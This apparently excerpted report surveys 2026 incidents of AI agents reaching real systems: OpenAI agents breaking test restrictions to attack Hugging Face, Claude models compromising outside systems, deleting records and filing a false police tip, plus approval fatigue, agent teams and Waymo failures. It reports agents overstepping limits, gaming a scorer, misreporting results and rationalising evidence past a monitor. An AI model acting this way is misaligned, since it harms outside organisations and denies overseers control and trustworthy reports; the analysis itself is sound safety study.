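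OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards because testers can't measure how dangerous a model would be without its restrictions if it refuses to attack anything. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. If each of the 700 attackers had decided independently, a 100-fold reduction would have left about seven. The real number might be lower because many agents joined only after others had made progress. It might also be higher because the result comes from a simulation of an event that OpenAI already understood.

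Slow detection was mostly due to human error. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI now has AI monitors that read its agents' reasoning, and calculates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the existing monitoring did work on 27 June, when staff received the alert, identified the test and let it continue. OpenAI hasn't explained why. Stopping a test loses time and may delay a model, which could have influenced their decision, or they may have thought it was harmless for agents to pass notes.

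### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents in several stages. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they had no internet access, but the tests were connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped with the tests.

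In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site for programmers. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of the fictional target in its test, and deleted some of the company's records. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In each case, the agent had worked alone.

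The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed milder behaviour, some of it from everyday use inside the company. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting round restrictions on paid data and running commands on a server through a basic software flaw. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier incidents. It considered most of the behaviour a form of persistence, in which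 Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but its instructions didn't rule out sending forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

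The tip did no direct harm, because the website marked it as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators. But the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

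The incidents differ in how the agents came to have access to real systems:

| Incident | Scale | How the agents reached real systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | About 700 agents | They broke through OpenAI's restrictions |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Seven runs, one agent in each | People left the internet connected by mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Nine of 43 runs | The institute allowed internet access on purpose |
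| False police tip | One run | The task involved using real websites |

Of these incidents, only the escape by OpenAI's agents required exceptional skill. Sending a false tip required almost no skill, and a much older model could have done it. The risk in that case came from what people had connected the model to and what they had forgotten to forbid.

OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own agents. Anthropic took much longer to find and report the tip. A single false form looks like any other form, so it is harder to notice than a large attack, which overloads servers and sets off alarms. Anthropic also took about seven months to find its January incident. Small incidents of this kind are therefore probably more common than the public record suggests, and a company that doesn't search its own records may never learn of them.

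### Warning or security failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, regards the attack on Hugging Face as a major warning. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the United Nations, agrees. Its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, calls the attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of one way people could lose control of AI. The panel adds that stopping these agents doesn't prove that people could stop more capable ones. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

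The technology news site Techdirt blames a failure of testing and security, and objects to saying that the agents went "rogue". A lot of evidence supports this view. OpenAI told its agents to practise hacking, removed safeguards, set some of them tasks with no solution and let the test continue after an alert. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the advisory firm IANS, also stresses gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The argument fits Anthropic's cybersecurity tests even better, since those models didn't have to escape from anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, "The cause was not a model deciding to break out."

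Calling these agents "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they abandoned their tasks to pursue their own plans. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercises, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score. But an agent can be misaligned without having independent plans. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve the tasks, but they instead tried to get the scorer to mark the tasks as solved, which OpenAI calls misaligned behaviour.

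Bad security explains how the agents got access to other people's computers, but not why they used it. The best evidence on why is Anthropic's second look at its own tests. In July Anthropic took a view close to Techdirt's and called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed the internet they could see was a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September.

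Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might be doing harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise that it came from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. One of the company's monitoring systems read the model's reasoning and accepted its justification for continuing.

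If the main problem is badly secured tests, agents should cause little trouble once companies isolate those tests properly. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction under normal product settings supports this explanation. If the main problem is instead how the models behave when they get stuck, milder versions of the incidents should turn up in ordinary work too. In September Anthropic thought the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. The October disclosure is some evidence against this, since models on ordinary tasks also worked around restrictions, though with far less serious results.

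Newer models may behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so more capable models don't always behave worse. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do with real systems. A 30% rate is also still high for an agent that a company might run thousands of times.

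### How serious the incidents were

All of these incidents appear to be deviations, the lowest of Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control. Neither account of the Hugging Face attack suggests losses near Apollo's threshold for bounded loss of control. The false police tip was about as minor as a deviation can be.

The Hugging Face attack was more serious by Apollo's other measure, how hard the system is to stop. OpenAI could switch its agents off once it knew what they were doing, because their models ran on its own computers. However, cleaning up meant rebuilding an entire group of machines, and the keys that one set of agents left behind let another set regain administrator access a week later. Switching off the agents that started an attack may not be enough to stop it if other agents can continue it.

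On the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale, the incidents are above level 1 because they affected outside organisations, although all of them began in tests or internal use. They are below level 4 because people could still intervene. Each would fit level 2 as an isolated incident, but agents from two leading companies reached real systems without authorisation several times in one year, which is a reason to place the pattern at level 3. However, people can correct course only if they notice a problem in time, and in July Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did.

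## Businesses letting AI agents act without approval

An AI agent that writes code or does office work for a business can wait for a person to approve each action. This is one of the simplest ways to keep control of an agent, but many businesses are giving it up because it takes staff time and slows the agent down.

The best data come from Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic sells. Until August 2026, its default settings required a person to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this prevented people from giving the agent a large task and walking away. People also stopped paying close attention to what they were approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". They could avoid the requests by running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment that limits the damage it can do, but a sandbox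 needs new configuration for each new capability. They could also turn the requests off with one setting.

### Who removes the approval step

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. People with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

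Experience may not explain all of this difference. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. Some people may also have wanted fewer approvals all along and taken a while to change the default setting.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but most interruptions seem to have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too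 much (17%).

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose steadily and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that people were giving the agent more freedom or harder work as well as using better models. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

Anthropic also studied about a million individual actions by agents that other businesses had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That low share is reassuring, but it still amounts to about 8,000 actions. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was also lower for the most complex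 tasks (67%), where approving every step is least practical, than for the simplest (87%).

By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users had set it up to run almost any command without their approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of command-line users in June had written rules letting some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals turned off entirely.

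Anthropic and employers have since changed the default. On 14 August, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its individual and team plans in "auto mode", in which software called a classifier checks each action in place of a person. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Many people who never chose to give up approvals now work without them unless they change a setting.

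### How many dangerous actions people catch

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they seem to examine whole plans more closely than single commands.

To test how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

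Anthropic's figures make it possible to work out how often the two checks caught the same commands:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both checks would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Tired reviewers therefore add very little to an automated check.

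Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits if customers let the agent work for longer. The testers also had less reason to be careful than real employees, because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic found a smaller difference in real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

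Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

The testers let through about 86% of dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as auto mode. Agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel out auto mode's benefit. That much extra use seems unlikely in the short run, since Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. So auto mode probably reduces accidents caused by a single obviously dangerous command.

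Letting an AI agent act without approval also means that people see less of what it is doing. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

### What approvals are worth to a firm

Suppose a firm's agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and each request takes an employee 20 seconds. That is about 67 minutes of work a day, which costs about $67 at $60 an hour. If the approvals prevent one $10,000 error every 1,000 days, they save an average of $10 a day, so the firm would be about $57 a day better off without them.

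Suppose the same error also costs people outside the firm $100,000, perhaps because the agent leaks their personal data. The approvals are now worth $110 a day to society, well above their cost. But they still save the firm only $10 a day, so it drops them unless it has to pay for the harm to others.

| Who pays for the error | Value of approvals to the firm | Cost to the firm | Better choice for the firm |
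|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays its own $10,000 | $10 a day | $67 a day | Drop approvals |
| Firm also pays outsiders $50,000 | $60 a day | $67 a day | Drop approvals |
| Firm also pays outsiders $100,000 | $110 a day | $67 a day | Keep approvals |

Approvals are worthwhile for the firm only if it expects to pay outsiders at least about $57,000 per error. A law that makes it liable for the full $100,000 may not be enough. If the victims have only a 50% chance of tracing the leak to the firm and winning their case, the firm expects to pay $50,000 and still drops the approvals.

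Making a firm liable for harm also can't keep tired employees attentive. If this firm's staff became less careful to the same degree as Anthropic's testers, whose refusal rate fell from 17% to 5%, the value of their approvals would fall from $110 a day to about $32. Even a firm that paid for all the harm would then do better to drop the approvals and spend the money on another safeguard.

A cheaper option is to require approval only for consequential actions. If 0.8% of the agent's 200 daily actions were irreversible, the same share as in Anthropic's sample, an employee would get fewer than two requests a day. Reviewing them would cost about 50 cents a day, and the employee would probably pay more attention to each one. The firm would have a reason to keep these checks even if it paid nothing for harm to others. But a person or software would have to recognise those actions in advance.

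### Why businesses give agents more work

Firms will hand over work only if agents can do it well enough. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested this with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The tasks were based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The best models at the time were approaching the experts in quality, and performance was improving at a roughly steady rate. The study also examined whether models under human oversight could do the tasks faster and more cheaply than experts alone.

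Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval chooses its fields by their share of the economy, even though AI's effects are very uneven. They write that many tasks already aren't worth the price of the best models. Their rival benchmark concentrates on fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, where they expect the best models to matter most. If they are right, firms will delegate to AI first where skilled work is expensive, and an average across the economy will understate how much those firms have delegated.

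The price of AI is also falling quickly. An Epoch AI study by David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen by about 47% every three months over three years, or about 13-fold a year (summarised in Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The cost of DNA sequencing, one of the fastest earlier declines, fell about a quarter as fast. Earlier research cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the annual fall in AI prices anywhere from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

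As computing gets cheaper, human approval becomes a larger share of the cost. Suppose the firm in the example spends $100 a day on computing for its agent and $67 on approvals, or 40% of the bill. A year later, the same computing costs less than $8. Approvals still cost $67, but they are now 90% of the bill and the obvious place to save money. In practice, the firm might spend the savings on a better model or on more agents, which would need more approvals.

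Approving every action could also become impossible as the number of agents grows. Stewart reports another Epoch estimate, by Jason Li, that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run between 30 million and 170 million agents based on leading models. If each agent asked for approval 200 times a day, one person working eight hours could handle about seven agents, so reviewing all of them would take between about 4 million and 24 million full-time workers. Demand for that many agents is uncertain.

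The quality of agents' work still keeps many firms from letting them act without approval. No model met Epoch's standard for an employee in Hong's November test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, which graded models on regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research, using the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

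In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A person approving each action would have found this mistake very hard to catch, because the command that set the limit would have looked harmless and the problem became visible only in the results.

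Epoch's experience also suggests that delegation could happen in jumps. A model that meets 65% of the criteria saves some time, but a person still has to find and fix its mistakes. Once the model reliably meets all of them, a business has little reason to keep a person checking its work. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and now partly automates that task in its daily work.

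### Failures in company systems

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was using a coding agent from Replit, whose product lets people build software by describing what they want. The agent wiped a company's live database, erasing records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored.

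Replit's AI agent deleted a live database that was protected only by an instruction in a chat. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on new code could not damage customers' data. It also promised easier recovery from backups and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. These measures mostly limit what the agent can do or make its mistakes reversible, so they don't depend on an employee noticing one bad request among hundreds.

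Anthropic has described three cases in which auto mode stopped agents used by Anthropic staff in time. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of computing and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In the third, an employee wanted an account that could only read billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

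The billing case shows how an agent's permissions can grow without anyone intending it. The employee had asked for very little access and might not have noticed the difference between two technical role names. But Anthropic chose these examples to show that auto mode works, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

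### When agents work in teams

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that having agents check each other often doesn't work as a replacement for human approval. They compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, using five Anthropic models. The teams for the software tasks had one project manager and eight programmers.

In one task the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average. A program that kept within the budget could treat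 only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

Teams often gave up far more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams missed about 16 or 17 more sepsis patients out of 28 than single agents did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but five points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A firm therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability or from how the model behaves alone.

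Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group often fail to help in an emergency. Each programmer wrote one part of the program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, or to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Some said that it was another agent's job. When the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, single agents' average advantage shrank from 24 points to about four. These behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

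Firms often want an agent to stay within its assigned role, since an agent that rewrites other people's work without permission can cause harm. Problems arise when every agent stays within its role and no role includes the safety of the whole product.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models but not others. The most reliable solution was for the project manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with the authority to change any part of the program. The written requirements seem to have made agents more cautious without leading them to test more, while making one programmer responsible for safety restored the testing and fixing.

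The study was funded through an Anthropic programme and covered only Anthropic's models. The researchers also chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, so the results don't show how common the problem is in business. They still matter for a firm that relies on automated approval, because auto mode checks whether an individual action is dangerous and can miss a program that fails to treat sick patients if each line looks safe.

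### How small delegations could add up

In the approval example, each firm makes a sensible choice when it drops approvals, but nobody decides whether the result is worthwhile overall. If 1,000 firms drop approvals, they can expect about one error a day between them. Together they would save $67,000 a day in staff time and lose $10,000 to errors, while people outside the firms would lose $100,000.

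*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government, even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a hostile AI system. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if people keep their legal rights. Changes in one area can also reinforce those in another. For example, firms that have replaced most of their staff could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

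As a business hands more work to AI agents, taking that work back can become harder. Suppose a firm gives its purchasing to one agent, its pricing to another the next year and its hiring to a third the year after. In the first year it could easily take purchasing back, because its former purchasing staff still work there. By the third year those staff have left, the pricing agent depends on the purchasing agent's records, and rivals have cut their costs by doing the same. The managers can still switch the agents off, but the firm might fail before it could replace them.

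One objection is that businesses can delegate work without giving up influence. Shareholders delegate to managers and still control a company, because they can judge its results and replace the managers. Businesses could keep control of AI agents in the same way, as long as people can tell good work from bad. This objection is stronger now, when Epoch's staff can see what is wrong with a model's work, than it would be if firms no longer employed anyone able to judge it.

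*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Progress might stall, or the disruption might provoke a reaction. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and governments can tax AI companies or require human decisions in certain fields. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people can prevent this loss of power, but think it would take international coordination, extensive regulation and new research. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether voters and governments would act while they still had enough influence to do so.

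AI systems might also help people notice that they are losing influence and advise them on how to keep it. That would help most where people are unaware of the danger, and less where each firm understands it but would lose business by acting alone, as a firm in the approval example would if it kept requiring approvals after its rivals had all dropped them.

The data on approvals are only limited evidence of gradual disempowerment. They show that people hand over more decisions as they get used to an agent, and that a developer can change how very many people work by changing a default. But a Claude Code user can bring approvals back by pressing two keys. It would be stronger evidence if firms had tried to take work back from agents and found they no longer could.

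## AI in fields where errors are costly

Taking work back from an AI system can be much harder when the system drives cars, diagnoses patients or helps to run a power grid. Companies can earn a lot from AI that works in these fields, where human mistakes already kill many people. But AI mistakes can kill people too, so regulators and professional bodies have more say over AI in these fields than over office software. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect this to keep adoption slow. They have been partly right about driverless taxis and medicine, but much less so about the use of AI to find flaws in essential software.

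### Why small faults become large ones

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is the best-known account of how a small fault turns into a disaster. It classifies systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, so nobody can pause the system to work out what is wrong.

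A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their staff are. He called these accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they result from how the system is built.

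Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps couldn't deliver any because workers had left two valves closed after maintenance. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, which stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Cooling water was escaping, but the operators concluded from their instruments that the reactor had too much, so they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. Each fault was small, and the operators' decisions made sense given what they could see.

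Coupling matters because it affects how far a fault spreads. Let *r* be the average number of further faults that each fault causes before anyone can step in. If *r* is below one, an initial fault leads to an average total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) faults, counting itself. The total is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is above one, the chain can keep growing until nothing is left to break. Slack lowers *r* by giving people time to isolate a fault, but they also have to understand the fault, which is harder in a complex system.

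An AI agent can make a system more complex, because its reasons are hard to inspect, and more tightly coupled, because it acts faster than people can follow. It could also help by spotting a fault before an operator would. Perrow warned that safety devices add parts that can interact with the rest of the system, and this applies to an AI monitor too.

Some researchers doubt that such accidents are inevitable. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found organisations that had run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. They attributed this to constant training, staff who could back each other up, and a habit of reporting mistakes. Perrow's theory also doesn't give an accident rate, so it is more useful for identifying where a fault would spread than for predicting how often one will.

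### Driverless taxis

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. The eleven years between them fit the view that AI is adopted slowly in dangerous work. By November 2026, the company was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Waymo's driverless mileage is now growing very fast. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles in March, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June. The roughly 50 million miles added in those three months are about as many as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, had for its whole study of 2021 to 2024.

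Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 182 crashes instead of about 1,023. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent. Waymo raises the human figure because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

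The independent study reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, and 68% fewer crashes that drivers would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how safe its cars are there. The record also can't rule out a rare disaster. If a kind of accident has never happened in 271 million miles, we can be 95% confident only that it happens less than about once every 90 million miles. At its recent pace, Waymo drives 90 million miles in less than six months.

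### Trouble on the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

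Waymo stopped its freeway service, rewrote the software and installed the new version on all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow.

Despite the fix, Waymo's cars had another 11 incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). In a separate incident on 6 November, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Five days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state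 freeways*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions in the closed lanes, so these incidents would not have appeared in its crash statistics. The department had to act on near misses to prevent the accident it feared, a car hitting road workers at speed.

Freeways are also more tightly coupled than city streets. A taxi that runs into trouble on a quiet street can usually stop, but stopping in fast traffic is dangerous. Even in a city, stopping doesn't always work. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars did this at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road and blocked traffic. Requesting help is a sensible precaution for one car,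 but here it made the whole fleet depend on one overloaded team.

### How regulators could reverse the expansion

California could withdraw part of Waymo's service because the company needs the state's permission to operate. Under rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test its cars for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then for at least 50,000 miles without one. It must also present a structured argument, with evidence, that its cars and operations are safe.

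The rules let the department limit a fleet's size and restrict where, how fast and in what weather it may drive. This allowed the state to ban Waymo from freeways but leave it running on city streets. A regulator that can only shut a company down completely may hesitate to act on a near miss. California has also used its power to shut a company down. Waymo's former rival Cruise lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

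Recalls are the federal equivalent. Waymo filed two on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision at a junction, where a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem before it filed the recall. It has no permanent remedy for the freeway problem yet, so its cars are staying off freeways for now. After an earlier recall over flooded roads, it similarly tightened its weather limits while it worked on a fix.

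Waymo can fix its cars quickly because it owns all of them. An ordinary carmaker has to write to thousands of owners and wait for them to visit a garage. But Waymo's central control also means that a software flaw is present in its whole fleet at once.

A recall may not fix the fault. In December 2025 Waymo told the federal regulator that it had updated its software because its cars, after stopping for school buses, sometimes drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. The regulator is now investigating whether the update worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations the regulator is examining happened after the update.

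Good oversight also depends on data. IIHS found that companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate unless a company volunteers its mileage. Of the companies in its study, only Waymo did. California's new rules require mileage data.

### What taxis can show about AI agents

Waymo's record is evidence that an AI system can do dangerous work more safely than people, without anyone approving each action. It is also evidence that a system can have an excellent average record and still repeat the same fault in unusual conditions.

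But the driving system does one job, on roads the company has already mapped, and drives millions of similar miles that can be measured. A general-purpose agent might write a contract in the morning and change a hospital's network settings in the afternoon, and there is no obvious unit, like a mile, for measuring how often it fails. Businesses also connect such agents to tools the developer never tested.

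Waymo's cars and OpenAI's agents also differ in what they can do when something stops them. A Waymo car barred from freeways takes another street, but when OpenAI cut its agents off from the internet in July, they looked for flaws that would get them back online. Waymo's record therefore shows little about whether people could take a general-purpose agent out of service if it treats restrictions as obstacles to its task.

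### Diagnosis in a simulation

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the results and settle on a diagnosis. The hardest test used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports these results:

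| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 83% correct | 36% correct |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% correct |

The doctors in the first row could use textbooks and the internet. Without them, doctors got 22% right, according to a report from the Korean news site iNews24 (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). The system also cut the estimated cost of reaching a diagnosis to between a third and a half that of existing systems, which would give hospitals a financial reason to want it.

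The comparison is less favourable to AI than it looks, because each doctor worked alone. Hospitals normally send such difficult cases to specialists or teams, and neither took part in the study. Сизов (2026) makes this point in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, and adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and some from Microsoft's panel method. The best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Medicine is therefore a better guide to general-purpose AI than taxis are, because the skill comes largely from models that people also use for many other tasks.

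Published hard cases also differ greatly from a normal day's patients, because every one involves an unusual disease. If 100 out of 100,000 patients have a particular rare disease, a system that recognises it 83% of the time finds 83 of them. If it also wrongly suspects the disease in 1% of everyone else, it raises 999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 13 is then right, and the other 12 patients may go through tests or treatment they don't need. Testing a system only on cases with a rare diagnosis doesn't measure how often it would raise false alarms.

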